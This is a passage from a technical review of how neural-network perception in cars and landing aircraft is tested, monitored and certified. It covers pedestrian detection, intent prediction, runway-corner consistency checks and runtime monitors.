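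The researchers then lowered each detector's confidence threshold until it missed as few foreground pedestrians as possible. At the lowest threshold, seven of the 44 detectors each still missed one of the 348 people. Lowering the threshold also produced many false detections. Even the detector with the fewest produced 0.48 per image, or almost five a second at ten images a second. Many of these would lie outside the car's path, but a car that braked for the rest would be undrivable. It would have to wait for further images to confirm a detection, and at 50 km/h it would travel 1.4 m for each additional image.

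The foreground category depends on an assumed speed. Feifel and colleagues calculated a limit of 22 m for a car at 30 km/h on a slippery road. The same formula gives a limit of about 44 m at 50 km/h, which would make many of the 1,269 people in the background count as safety-critical.

The category also leaves out everybody who is mostly hidden, including a child just emerging from between parked cars. That child is probably in more danger than a fully visible adult 20 m away. The new score is better than the old one for choosing a detector, but a network with a low foreground miss rate may still miss the people most at risk.

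*EPSM* (2025) proposes a score that also covers lane detection and weights errors by how severe their consequences would be. The paper warns that such a score cannot guarantee a vehicle's safety. This is true of any score for single images, because it does not account for the controller or the order in which the misses occur.

### Searching for a collision instead

Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2019), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, look for individual collisions and do not calculate a probability. Their example is an emergency braking system with a neural network that recognises obstacles. Searching all possible images for one that causes a crash would take far too long, so they first find the situations where the network's answer can affect whether the car crashes.

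To do this, they simulate the braking system twice, once with a perfect detector in place of the real network and once with a detector that is always wrong. If the car collides even with the perfect detector, the cause is the controller or a physical limit. Missed detections don't cause a collision in situations where the car stays safe even with the wrong detector. The outcome depends on the network only in the remaining situations, so the search for images concentrates on those.

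For the car at 50 km/h, this rules out every case in which a person appears less than 16.2 m ahead or will have left the car's path before it arrives. In the remaining cases, the method varies features of the scene, such as the obstacle's position and the brightness, and runs the real network on the resulting images. When it finds a region of misclassified images, it simulates the whole system in that region to check whether the car crashes. The simulation is essential because a single missed detection at 40 m is usually harmless.

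The search has the advantage over the Markov models of not assuming that misses are independent. If the network fails to recognise an obstacle in a certain light, it will fail in image after image of the simulated approach, and the car will crash. Engineers can then inspect that concrete scene and add it to the training data. The disadvantage is that the search does not show how often such a scene occurs on real roads.

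The two methods work well together because a search can find the conditions in which misses persist, and an engineer can then build a separate Markov model for each condition.

### A pedestrian who moves

The obstacle in the CARLA tests was a parked car, and the pedestrians in the studies by Badithela and colleagues stood still. A stationary obstacle is either in the car's path or not, so its distance is enough to describe it. For a person who is walking, the model must also include their sideways position, speed and direction. With ten distances, ten sideways positions and ten combinations of speed and direction, the engineer has to estimate 1,000 detection rates instead of ten, and 5,000 images would provide an average of five for each rate.

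The car also has to act earlier. A person who is 3 m to the side of the car's path and walks towards it at 1.4 m/s will step into it after 2.1 s. If the car starts 30 m away and travels at 50 km/h, it will then be 0.2 m from them. To stop in time, the car has to recognise the danger within the first second, while the person is still at least 1.6 m outside its path. Even if it detects the person in every image, it also has to predict where they are going.

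A car can hit a person its system has detected if the system loses track of their movement. This happened in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, when an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road at night. According to the NTSB's report on the crash, HAR-19/03, the system first detected her 5.6 s before the impact. The car was then about 110 m away and travelling at around 44 mph. By the braking figures used above, it needed only about 30 m to stop.

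The system never classified her as a pedestrian, but switched several times between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. With each change it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it repeatedly predicted that she would stay where she was or travel along the neighbouring lane, although she was walking steadily across the road. It detected that she was in the car's way only 1.2 s before the impact. The designers had programmed it to wait another second before braking, to avoid reacting to false alarms, and the car hit her at 39 mph. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the safety driver's failure to watch the road.

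This approach would count as a success in a table of detection rates, because the sensors reported an object at her position long before the car had to brake. A Markov model could represent the failure only if its state included the current label and the length of the stored track. A system that had kept her positions under any label, even a wrong one, could have worked out that she was crossing.

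*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Pan, Nenchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a backup system that does not depend on labels. It has its own lidar and can brake independently of the main system. It uses the planned route to calculate the corridor that the car's body will sweep through, and discards all lidar points outside it. When an object suddenly enters the corridor, the system can measure its position before it can reliably estimate its speed. It therefore brakes on position alone. Normally it first waits for a fixed number of scans to confirm that the object is still in the corridor, but it skips this wait when a nearby object obstructs a large enough part of the path. Once it has a reliable speed estimate, it also checks whether the object will still be in the way when the car arrives.

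Such a system could have started to brake in Tempe as soon as the woman entered the corridor within braking distance, however the main system had classified her. It would not save the person who starts 3 m from the car's path, because they enter the corridor only when the car is 0.2 m away.

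## Verifying predictions of what a pedestrian will do

A car has to slow down before the pedestrian who starts 3 m from its path reaches the road, so it has to act on a prediction. Engineers can check a distance estimate against lidar, but no instrument measures what a pedestrian is about to do, so it is hard to define an error in the prediction, let alone limit it.

### Two labels for the same pedestrian

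Rasouli, Kotseruba and colleagues (2019) point out in *PIE* that labeling pedestrians' intentions truthfully would require interviewing people on the street. They instead filmed six hours of driving in Toronto and showed observers a short clip of each of 1,842 pedestrians. Fifteen observers per clip rated whether the person wanted to cross, and the average rating became the intention label. A separate label records whether the person then crossed in front of the car.

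By these labels, 898 people wanted to cross but did not cross in front of the car, 512 wanted to and did, 430 did not want to and did not, and two crossed although the observers saw no sign that they wanted to. A network that reproduced the observers' judgements perfectly would therefore be wrong about whether 900 of the 1,842 people (49%) crossed.

Suppose a network gives a 90% chance that a woman at the kerb will cross. She wants to cross, but she waits because an approaching driver does not slow down. The prediction is right if the label records her intention, but has a large error if the label records whether she crossed. If the driver had slowed down, she would have crossed and the same prediction would have been correct under both labels, although she was no different when the network made it.

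A perception contract needs a true state that exists when the camera takes the image. The gap to the car ahead is such a state, but whether a pedestrian will cross depends partly on what the approaching car does next. If the labels record whether pedestrians crossed, a limit on the measured error therefore holds only for cars driven like those in the recordings. If the labels record observers' judgments of whether pedestrians intended to cross, the limit applies to disagreement with those observers, who may all be wrong.

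Driving customs affect the crossing label in the same way. *Pedestrian Intention and Trajectory Prediction in Unstructured Traffic Using IDD-PeD* (Bokkasam, Gangisetty and colleagues, 2025) shows a pedestrian in a South Asian city who hesitates and does not cross because the car drives on. In a comparable scene from Toronto, the car gives way and the pedestrian crosses.

Intention labels also depend partly on the car. *Can Reasons Help Improve Pedestrian Intent Estimation?* (2024) adds reasons to the Toronto labels, such as that the person intends to cross because the car is slow. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *PSI*, ask more narrowly whether the person intends to cross in front of this car before it arrives. Between 9 and 24 people answered this question for every frame of 196 encounters. In over 30% of the encounters, there was a moment when fewer than half of them agreed on any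 one answer. The Toronto observers agreed much more closely, but their question was easier, and the PSI encounters all involved a potential conflict.

### How the predictors work

Most predictors use about half a second of video of a person, or 16 images. A detector and a tracker locate the person in each image. Other networks may estimate body pose and head direction, and detect surroundings such as a crosswalk or traffic light. The car's speed is another input. Another network, often a transformer, combines these inputs over time and returns a score between 0 and 1. The system predicts that the person will cross if the score exceeds a threshold.

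Researchers report accuracy, AUC and F1. Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct. AUC is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen pedestrian who crosses a higher score than a randomly chosen one who doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5. F1 combines the share of crossing pedestrians the network finds with the share of its crossing predictions that are correct, and has a maximum of 1.

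*Multi-Context Fusion Transformer for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction in Urban Environments* (Li, Zhong and Müller, 2025) tests a transformer on PIE and on JAAD, an older dataset of short clips. Its gaze and gesture inputs are hand-annotated labels, so the results leave out the errors a car would make in perceiving gaze and gestures.

In *GLANCE-LT*, Vinkestijn and You (2026) predicted pedestrian behaviour further ahead. They calculated that a surprised driver takes about 2.5 s to stop from 30 km/h and 3.4 s from 70 km/h, yet only 14 of the 40 papers they reviewed test predictions beyond 2 s. They used a vision-language model, which takes images and text, to check seven cues, such as head direction, whether the pedestrian is waiting, and the traffic light, and then combined its score with a conventional predictor's.

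| Study | Test data | Time ahead | Accuracy | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Zhong and Müller | JAAD, mostly crossers | 1–2 s | 74% | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Li, Zhong and Müller | JAAD, everyone | 1–2 s | 93% | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Li, Zhong and Müller | PIE | 1–2 s | 90% | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Vinkestijn and You | PIE | 1 s | 87% | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Vinkestijn and You | PIE | 3 s | 84% | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Vinkestijn and You | PIE | 4 s | 81% | 0.84 | 0.66 |
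| Vinkestijn and You | JAAD, after training on PIE | 4 s | 57% | 0.56 | 0.47 |

The accuracy figures overstate how well the models predict. Models score higher on the full JAAD set partly because it adds 2,100 people who are away from the road and not crossing (*TrajFusionNet*, 2025). On PIE, a program that always predicted "will not cross" would be right about 73% of the time. The result in the last row is close to guessing, but it comes from only 59 samples. The language model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, is far behind the best models of late 2026, so a newer one might do better, but replacing it with a smaller, newer model changed F1 by no more than 0.02 at 2 to 4 s.

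High scores can also come from a different task. *VRU-CIPI* (Abdelrahman, Abdel-Aty and Tran, 2025) reports 96.45% accuracy in predicting which crosswalk a waiting person will take, using fixed roadside cameras.

### Learning the driver instead of the pedestrian

The car's speed is a good predictor of whether a pedestrian will cross. *Feature Importance in Pedestrian Intention Prediction* (2024) reports that a model given only the speed reaches an AUC of 0.83 on the PIE dataset. Most people in the recordings crossed when the car was stationary or slow, often because the driver had already seen them and given way, so the model has partly learned to recognise the driver's decision.

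Predictions of crossing are poor when the car is accelerating or moving fast, which is when they matter most. In 17 test cases a person crossed although the car was accelerating, and the five networks in the study each predicted between two and seven of these crossings. *Diving Deeper Into Pedestrian Behavior Understanding* (Rasouli and Kotseruba, 2024) reports that the best model's average precision fell from 0.95 with the car stationary to 0.16 above 30 km/h. Part of this fall occurs because average precision depends on how common crossers are, and they made up 79% of the samples with the car stationary but only 3.6% above 30 km/h. Even so, with a score of 0.16, most of the alarms at that speed would be false.

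Predictions also change from moment to moment. The same model was right for 89% of samples, but consistently right for only 80% of pedestrians.

Body language is of limited help in predicting whether a pedestrian will cross. Vinkestijn and You found that four seconds ahead, 73% of crossers had their head turned towards the road, compared with 37% of non-crossers. If 27% of people cross, as in their data, then 42% of those with their head turned will cross, as will 14% of the others.

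### What an uncertainty score adds

A predictor would be much more useful if it also gave a reliable indication of when it was likely to be wrong. Ashayer, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion*, added an uncertainty score to a network trained on PSI. The score measures how far the network's internal representation of a case lies from those of the training cases. The researchers then discarded the 20% of test cases with the highest uncertainty.

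The paper's abstract says this raised accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points, but the results table shows gains about ten times as large. Accuracy rose from 88.8% to 93.5% on the first version of PSI and from 70.8% to 75.2% on the larger second version. If the abstract were right, using the score to discard cases would be little better than discarding them at random.

Even the larger gain is not enough to rely on. Of 1,000 cases from the second version, the network gets 292 wrong, and 198 of those errors remain after it discards the 200 most uncertain cases. In one example, parked cars hid a pedestrian's legs. The network gave the pedestrian a 23% chance of crossing, with almost the same low uncertainty as for a person in plain view on a crosswalk. A car also still has to drive past the pedestrians in the most uncertain 20% of cases, and the only safe way to do so is to treat them as people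 who may cross.

Some of the network's inputs come from written explanations by the people who judged the pedestrians' intentions, so these inputs may contain part of the answer. The network would probably be less accurate in a car, where it would not have these explanations.

### Assuming the worst

Engineers can avoid predicting a pedestrian's intent by computing a worst-case occupancy, the set of all places the pedestrian could reach by a given time without exceeding an assumed top speed. The car then plans to stay out of that set. If the car detects the pedestrian and the pedestrian moves no faster than assumed, the car cannot hit them.

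This makes the car drive very slowly. At 1.5 m/s a pedestrian covers 3 m in 2 s, while a car at 50 km/h covers 28 m. A car that plans two seconds ahead therefore has to treat the next 28 m of its path as potentially blocked by everyone within 3 m of it. On a city street, that includes nearly everyone near the kerb.

A more careful calculation allows the car to pass some of these people. Suppose the car travels at speed v, its brakes act after a delay τ, and it then slows at a rate a. It can still stop until it is vτ + v²/(2a) away from the point where the person would enter its path. From there, it reaches that point in τ + v/(2a) seconds if it does not brake. A person moving at speed u cannot get in front of it if they start at least

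u(τ + v/(2a))

to the side of its path. The table uses a delay of 0.3 s and braking at 8 m/s², as before.

| Car's speed | Distance needed from a walker (1.5 m/s) | Distance needed from a runner (4 m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 1.8 m | 4.7 m |
| 30 km/h | 1.2 m | 3.3 m |
| 10 km/h | 0.7 m | 1.9 m |

A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.3 m lane passes 0.75 m from the kerb. It would have to slow to about 11 km/h for anyone standing at the kerb who might start to walk. If they might run, no speed is low enough, because a runner covers 1.2 m before the brakes act. The formula also does not cover people who walk into the side of the car.

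*Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes* (2023) describes a pedestrian on a zebra crossing whose worst-case set, which covers everywhere they could reach, keeps two automated vehicles from proceeding. The paper computes smaller sets from recorded paths of people behaving in a similar way. *Towards Safe and Reliable Autonomous Driving* (2024) trains a network to produce the sets and scores them by their area and by how many real paths they contain. Both methods let the car proceed more often, but their guarantees then depend on recordings of how people usually behave.

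### Agreeing on what is reasonable

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the set of driving rules that gave the safe following gap, replaces physical limits with limits on what road users can reasonably be expected to do. For a pedestrian, these could include a top speed and whether they have priority. The car must avoid every collision in which the pedestrian stays within the limits, even if they emerge from behind a parked car. If the pedestrian exceeds these limits, the car is not to blame.

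A computer can apply such rules by starting from the worst-case set and removing whatever the rules exclude. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) does this for other cars, removing the places they could reach only by ignoring a no-passing sign. For pedestrians, one rule might be that a person standing at the kerb away from a crossing does not step out when a car is less than two seconds away. Assuming this rule alone would let the car pass them at 50 km/h instead of 11 km/h.

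The main objection is that the proof shows only that the car would not be to blame for a collision. A child who runs after a ball breaks the rule, and the car may hit the child without breaking any rule itself. If one in 10,000 people at the kerb steps out against the rule, a car that passes 200 people at the kerb each day will encounter someone stepping out about every 50 days. Whether the car hits that person depends on how far away they are, which the proof does not cover.

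Cameras and lidar can measure whether people keep to the limits, which is an advantage over predicting intent. Engineers can count how often pedestrians exceed a given speed or step out in front of a close car. *Predicting Pedestrian Crossing Behavior in Germany and Japan* (2024) studies a suitable quantity, the time gap between cars in which people choose to cross. The limits would have to differ between places. Bokkasam and colleagues report that in the traffic they filmed, drivers rarely give way even at crosswalks, and pedestrians keep adjusting their speed and path to get through.

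### Regions around a predicted path

Conformal prediction, used earlier to set error limits for single images, can also put a region around a predicted path. The error for each recorded pedestrian is the largest distance between the predicted and actual positions over, say, the next two seconds. The limit calculated from these errors is used as a radius around the predicted path, and a new pedestrian stays within it with the chosen probability, even if the predictor is poor.

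A poor predictor gives a large region. In tests by Jing and colleagues, the average error in the final position grew from 27 pixels at 0.5 s to 97 pixels at 1.5 s. With the camera from the earlier pinhole examples, 97 pixels corresponds to 1.9 m for a person 20 m away, so a region that covers 95% of people would often reach from the pavement into the car's path. Guaranteeing a small risk also takes a lot of data. Even if all 1,842 people in PIE were used for calibration, the method could not guarantee a risk below one in 1,843.

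More seriously, the guarantee is an average over all pedestrians, most of whom do not cross. In the tests by Rasouli and Kotseruba, only 25 of the 692 samples with the car above 30 km/h were of people who crossed. A region drawn as if everyone would stay on the pavement could miss all 25 and still contain the pedestrian in 96% of the samples. Engineers can calibrate separately for people who cross, but the car needs the region before it can identify them.

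The guarantee also requires new pedestrians to be exchangeable with the recorded ones, but pedestrians react to the car. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a car approaching a group on the pavement, some of whom are more likely to step out if it slows down, because they think it is giving way. A car that uses the predictions will slow down at different moments from the human drivers in the recordings, so people will behave differently around it. Engineers could record new data with the automated car, but each change to its planning software could alter people's behaviour again.

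Relying on the prediction can hide its errors. Suppose the network has learned that people do not cross in front of fast cars. When the car is going fast, the network predicts that nobody will cross, so the car does not slow down. Most people then wait, which makes the prediction look right, but anyone who does cross steps out in front of a car that has not slowed.

### When a prediction may change how the car drives

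A predictor can be used without proof of its accuracy if the car already follows a rule that is safe under stated assumptions and the predictor can only slow it further. The car still obeys the rule when the predictor misses a pedestrian who crosses. False alarms delay the car and may surprise the driver behind. On the PIE dataset, the network of Li, Zhong and Müller identified 81% of the pedestrians who crossed one to two seconds ahead, which would give the car useful extra time to slow down in most cases.

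If slowing down encourages a pedestrian to step out, the car must not speed up again just because the next image gives a lower score. Until it has passed the pedestrian, it should stay slow enough to stop.

The same network is not nearly accurate enough to relax a safety rule. If 28% of people cross, about one in 14 of its predictions that someone will not cross is wrong. A car that drove past at 50 km/h because of such a prediction would be relying on the pedestrian to notice it and wait. To show that fewer than one in a million of these predictions is wrong, engineers would need about three million independent encounters without an error, recorded with the car driving as it would in service. PIE contains 1,842 encounters, all with a human driver.

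Predictions can still let a car relax precautions that the safety proof does not require. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with a Safety Guarantee for Automated Driving* (2020) describes a planner for driving among other vehicles that combines an optimistic plan with a backup plan for the worst case. A car could treat pedestrians the same way. If someone is standing by a crosswalk 40 m ahead and the car is travelling at 50 km/h, it can wait 1.7 s before it has to brake. A prediction that the person will not cross could justify holding speed and taking more images during that time, instead of braking gently at once. If the person might still step out after 1.7 s, the car has to brake hard, and the wrong prediction results in an uncomfortable stop for its passengers.

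## Checking the estimate during operation

The proofs and measurements described so far hold only in the conditions that engineers assumed or sampled, and an aircraft or car can leave those conditions without warning. Because the true state is unknown in operation, a runtime monitor has to rely on the image, the estimate, the network's internal values and the other sensors. It can use contract preimages or weakest assumptions, both described earlier. In landing, it can also use the known shape of the runway.

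### Corners with a stated uncertainty

For their 2025 landing system, Valentin and colleagues trained a network to locate the runway's four corners and report a standard deviation for each corner's row and column. To find a corner, the network scores every cell of a coarse grid, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the cells' positions, so the result can fall between pixels.

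The training penalty, called the negative log-likelihood, keeps the standard deviations honest. For an error e and a reported standard deviation σ, it is, up to a constant,

e²/(2σ²) + ln σ

If the error is 2 pixels, the penalty is 2.0 for σ = 1, 1.2 for σ = 2 and 1.5 for σ = 4. Reporting too little uncertainty is expensive, and so is reporting too much. Over many similar images, the lowest penalty comes from a σ equal to the root-mean-square error. (The formula printed in the paper counts the logarithm twice, which would make σ about 29% too small if the code did the same.)

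The researchers used 10,093 images from the original LARD dataset for training and 1,261 for validation, and cropped each to a 224-pixel square containing the runway. If the runway did not fit, they shrank the image first. The mean error was 0.5 to 0.8 pixels, depending on the network, but half a pixel in a shrunken image can be a full pixel or more in the original. The uncertainties were nearly calibrated, meaning the true corners fell within the reported ranges about as often as they should. The researchers suggest increasing every σ by about 20% for safety-critical use.

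The validation images were chosen at random from the dataset, so they probably show many of the same runways as the training images. Errors on new runways could be much larger, as they were in Daedalean's flights.

Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues (2026), in *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions*, provide evidence from real flights, using an Airbus dataset of over a million landing images taken by day, at dusk, at dawn and at night. They added uncertainty outputs to an already trained network without changing its corner estimates. The uncertainties were well calibrated in normal conditions. But in fog at Charlotte, which was unlike the training images, the network failed in several images and the reported uncertainties did not consistently rise.

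### Testing whether the corners agree

Satellite receivers have a similar problem, because a faulty satellite does not announce its fault. A receiver needs four satellites to compute its position and clock error. If it has more, it can check whether all the signals fit one position, a method called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). Valentin and colleagues adapted it to runway corners:

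1. Find the pose that best fits the four corners, giving less weight to corners with a large σ.
2. Calculate where the corners would appear in the image from that pose.
3. Divide each remaining mismatch by its σ, square the results and add them up.
4. Reject the image if the sum is too large.

Four corners give eight measurements and the pose has six unknowns, so two independent mismatches remain after the fit. If the errors follow the bell curves that the network predicted, the sum s follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom and exceeds a threshold c with probability e^(−c/2). For a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, c = −2 ln 0.001 ≈ 13.8.

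The algorithm printed in the paper has the acceptance rule backwards. It calculates the chi-square density of the sum s, ½e^(−s/2), and rejects the image if the density is above a threshold. The density is highest when s = 0, so this rule would reject images whose corners fit perfectly and accept the worst ones. The paper's text gives the correct rule, which is to raise an alert when s exceeds the threshold. Later work by Beyer Bruvik and colleagues also has the correct rule. Reversing the inequality would not quite fix the algorithm, because a threshold on the density is not the false-alarm rate. For example, rejecting densities below 0.001 would give false alarms in 0.2% of images.

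The test depends heavily on calibration. If the true errors are 20% larger than reported, s grows by 44% and the false-alarm rate at a threshold of 13.8 rises from 0.1% to 0.8%. If the network reports too much uncertainty, false alarms become rarer but the test misses more faults. The paper recommends slight underconfidence to keep the test sensitive, but by its own account of how the test works, underconfidence makes the test less sensitive.

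To try the test on faults, the researchers moved the far end of the runway by 184 m in the network's estimates for the validation images, copying a mistake the network had made. The resulting sums were clearly separate from the normal ones. The paper does not report a detection rate or results for smaller errors, so the experiment shows only that the test catches one large and distinctive fault.

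### When every corner agrees on the wrong pose

The test detects disagreement between corners, so it misses any error that puts the corners where they would appear from a different pose. Suppose the network mistakes a stretch of taxiway half as long and half as wide as the runway for the runway itself. From 1,000 m away and 52 m up, this stretch looks the same as the full runway from 2,000 m away and 105 m up. The solver returns the second pose, and the mismatch is zero. Both poses lie on a 3° descent path, so the estimate also shows no deviation from the glide path.

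If the software mistakes a parallel runway of the same size for the correct one, its position estimate is off sideways by the distance between the two runways. The system described in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) passes the runway candidate with the highest confidence score to the pose solver, so it could choose a clearly visible wrong runway over a hazy correct one. Airports with parallel runways supply about 64% of the images in LARD 2.0. When Valentin and colleagues trained a later network on that dataset, they had to paint a coloured mark in a corner of each of these images to show which runway they meant.

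The test can also miss smaller errors this way. Valentin and colleagues note that it gets weaker as the corners' errors become more correlated, and cannot detect a fault if they are perfectly correlated. For example, a slightly rotated camera mount shifts all four corners together, which looks like a turn of the aircraft.

### How large a hidden error can be

A pose can pass the test and still be wrong, so Beyer Bruvik and colleagues calculate a protection level, a limit on the pose error that holds with a chosen probability even if the test has missed a fault. For each corner, they find the error that would shift the pose most while leaving the least mismatch, and calculate how large that error could be before the test would probably catch it. They then add an allowance for ordinary noise. If the protection level exceeds the alert limit, the largest error the operation can tolerate, the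 system marks itself unavailable and the aircraft relies on other instruments.

They simulated a runway 3 km long and 50 m wide, with a standard deviation of one pixel in each corner coordinate and a permitted risk of one in 100,000. With four corners, the protection level along the track was over 400 m at a distance of 1 km and over 700 m at 2 km. Sideways and vertically it was between 24 and 52 m. These limits are too wide for a landing, but there are two ways to tighten them:

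- *More keypoints.* With 20 points along the runway's edges, the along-track limit at 1 km fell to about 32 m.
- *Orientation from another instrument.* If gyroscopes supply the aircraft's orientation, the solver has only three unknowns. At 2 km, the limits fell to under 140 m along the track, about 2.5 m sideways and 6 m vertically.

The calculation assumes that each corner is faulty in one image out of 10,000, independently of the others. Satellite operators have decades of fault records, but nobody has measured such a rate for neural networks. With four corners, the check can handle only one faulty corner at a time. If the true rate were 1%, two of the four would be faulty in about 0.06% of images, which is 60 times the whole risk budget. Faults are also unlikely to be independent, since the same patch of fog can hide both far corners.

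### Looking inside the network

In 2026, Valentin and colleagues examined whether a landing network relies on the runway or on incidental features of its training images. Their network divides an image into 256 patches and describes each with 384 numbers. They used dictionary learning to find 512 recurring patterns, or atoms, such that a mixture of eight approximates the description of any patch. They then compared how often each atom was active in images from four of the sources in LARD 2.0. They labelled the half of the atoms whose activity varied least between sources as content and the other half as style.

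The displayed content atoms responded to runway markings, tarmac edges and the horizon, while the style atoms responded to textures and rendering artefacts. The final layer, which computes the corner positions, placed 82% of its weight on content atoms. This is reassuring, but the score also depends on how often an atom is active, and atoms that respond to all four sources may be active more often.

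The study's second network, trained from scratch, placed 80% of its weight on content but had a median error of 3.2 pixels, compared with 1.9 for the first, so the share of content does not explain accuracy. The researchers did not switch off individual atoms to see whether the estimates changed, so they have not shown that the content atoms cause good estimates. An atom that responds to clear sky would also count as content if all four sources show mostly clear skies.

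They also built a monitor that checks whether enough of the right atoms are active. It uses 34 of the 512 atoms, and 78% of those are content atoms. It had an AUC of 0.96 when distinguishing runway images from parts of the same images that contained no runway corners. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a monitor with this AUC and a 1% false-alarm rate misses 44% of the bad images. The bad images were artificial, and they did not test the monitor on fog or on a taxiway, where the atoms for tarmac edges would probably still be active.

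### Monitoring the conditions

Another kind of monitor checks whether the vehicle is still in its operational design domain. Mitra and colleagues describe how to train one with Scenic, a programming language for describing ranges of scenes, and a toolkit called VerifAI. A Scenic program might specify that the sun can be at any angle within a range and that a car is parked somewhere along the kerb. VerifAI draws random scenes from the program, runs them in a simulator and records which end safely. A learning algorithm then uses these results to build a monitor that predicts whether a scene will end safely, using only quantities the vehicle can measure.

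*Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* describes a monitor that uses sequences of measurements to warn that the vehicle is about to leave its operational design domain. The method improves the monitor with counterexamples, which are cases the monitor gets wrong, and needs no access to the network's internals. According to Mitra and colleagues, researchers have demonstrated such monitors for driving and for aircraft taxiing and landing.

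In the landing study by Li and colleagues, such a monitor could learn the irregular region of sun angles and light levels in which glare hides the runway. It would be less reliable where safety depends on something the vehicle cannot measure, such as wear on the runway paint. If a safe scene and an unsafe one produce the same measurements, the monitor must accept or reject both. It also cannot learn about conditions that nobody wrote into the program. The thesis *Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving* adds that existing methods do not express the domain in numbers or offer a general way to monitor learned components.

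Out-of-distribution detectors do not need a list of conditions. One type measures how far the network's internal description of an image lies from those of the training images. The uncertainty score for pedestrians described earlier is of this type, and it failed to detect most of the network's errors. Another type runs several separately trained networks and raises an alarm when their outputs differ, but networks trained on the same images may all make the same mistake. Detectors of either type can also raise an alarm for an unusual image that the network handles correctly, or fail to raise one for a familiar-looking image that it gets wrong.

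### Comparing with another sensor

A second sensor can catch errors that are consistent with the camera's images. In the taxiway example, a radio altimeter would read about 52 m when the camera's estimate was 105 m, and a satellite position accurate to 10 m would reveal the error in distance. The satellite check is unavailable when the signal is jammed, and replacing a jammed signal is one of the main reasons for having the camera.

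If two independent estimates have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, their difference has a standard deviation of √(σ₁² + σ₂²). Suppose a car measures the gap with a camera and a radar, whose standard deviations are 2 m and 0.3 m. An alarm that triggers when the two measurements differ by more than 6.7 m then has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The car in the earlier example could tolerate an overestimate of 11.25 m, and this check would miss a camera fault of that size about 1% of the time. The check works only if the radar is measuring the same vehicle as the camera, and it does not help if the radar ignores stationary cars.

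The Airbus system feeds the camera's position estimate into a Kalman filter, which combines it with data from other navigation sensors and weights each source by its stated uncertainty. Klushyn and colleagues warn that such a filter would give the camera too much weight in unfamiliar conditions. They also found that the uncertainty estimates were less well calibrated for the position than for the corners, partly because the calculation treats the camera's calibration parameters as exact.

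The filter also assumes that errors in successive images are independent. The researchers avoid smoothing over time for this reason, but the errors can still be correlated. If an error lasts 3 seconds, as in Daedalean's flights, and the camera takes six images a second, the filter treats one error repeated in 18 images as 18 independent errors and underestimates the uncertainty by a factor of about four.

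### False alarms, missed faults and delay

A lower threshold catches more faults but rejects more good images. The table applies the corner test to an approach of 540 images. The last column is for a fault that leaves a mismatch of five standard deviations in a single image.

| False alarms per image | Reject above | Expected false alarms per approach | Faults missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 | 5.4 | 2% |
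| 0.1% | 13.8 | 0.54 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 23.0 | 0.005 | 38% |

If every rejected image led to a go-around and false alarms were independent, the 0.1% setting would abort about 42% of good approaches. A more sensible policy is to discard a rejected image, rely briefly on the inertial sensors and go around only if rejections continue. At six images a second, waiting for three rejections in a row delays the alarm by a third of a second. An aircraft at 70 m/s on a 3° path descends only 1.2 m in that time, but the same delay would use up most of the error budget for the car using adaptive cruise control.

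Single images cannot show how long a fault lasts or how quickly a monitor would respond. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *PASS* that existing runway datasets consist mainly of single images. Their simulator generates data for developing monitors, in the form of continuous landing approaches with camera images, inertial measurements and adjustable faults.

### What the vehicle does after an alarm

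An alarm is useful only if the vehicle can respond without using the estimate that the monitor has just rejected. In landing, the response is a go-around, which the aircraft can fly using its inertial sensors and altimeter. Below a certain height, the alarm comes too late because the aircraft keeps descending at first. Suppose the engines and controls take 2 seconds to respond and the aircraft then accelerates upwards at 2 m/s². At the descent rate above, it loses about 11 m before it starts to climb. If the alarm comes below that height, the wheels touch the ground first, which is tolerable only if the aircraft is over the runway. At greater heights, a false alarm mainly wastes fuel and time, so the monitor can be fairly sensitive.

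In adaptive cruise control, the usual response is to hand control back to the driver, which is not safe by itself. If the driver takes 2.5 seconds to react instead of the system's 0.5, the minimum safe gap in the earlier example grows from 34 to 94 m, and the car is following at 45 m. The car therefore has to slow down while it alerts the driver. Braking at 2 m/s² for those 2.5 seconds adds only about 6 m to the gap if the car ahead holds its speed, so the monitor has to raise the alarm before the gap becomes critical. The car should also keep any emergency braking that relies on radar alone, and it must be able to stop without the driver's help, because the drivers in the BlueCruise crashes did not respond.

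For pedestrians, the only response is to brake, and how hard depends on what the monitor has detected. If a second sensor finds an object in the car's path, the car should brake fully, as in the lidar system of Pan and colleagues. An alarm that the camera has become unreliable doesn't show whether anyone is there, and braking hard on an empty road endangers the people behind. Slowing from 50 to 30 km/h is a better first response, since it shortens the stopping distance from 16.2 to 6.8 m. At a gentle 3 m/s², this takes 1.9 seconds and about 21 m, so it protects people further down the road but comes too late for someone who is already stepping out.

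## What regulators and standards ask for

Before a camera-based landing system enters service, the aircraft maker has to satisfy an aviation authority, which is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States. As of December 2026, neither has final rules for learned systems, so applicants work from guidance and negotiate the details project by project. Carmakers already have binding rules for emergency braking, but those rules require tests of the finished vehicle and set no requirements for the neural network inside it.

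### Why DO-178C fits networks badly

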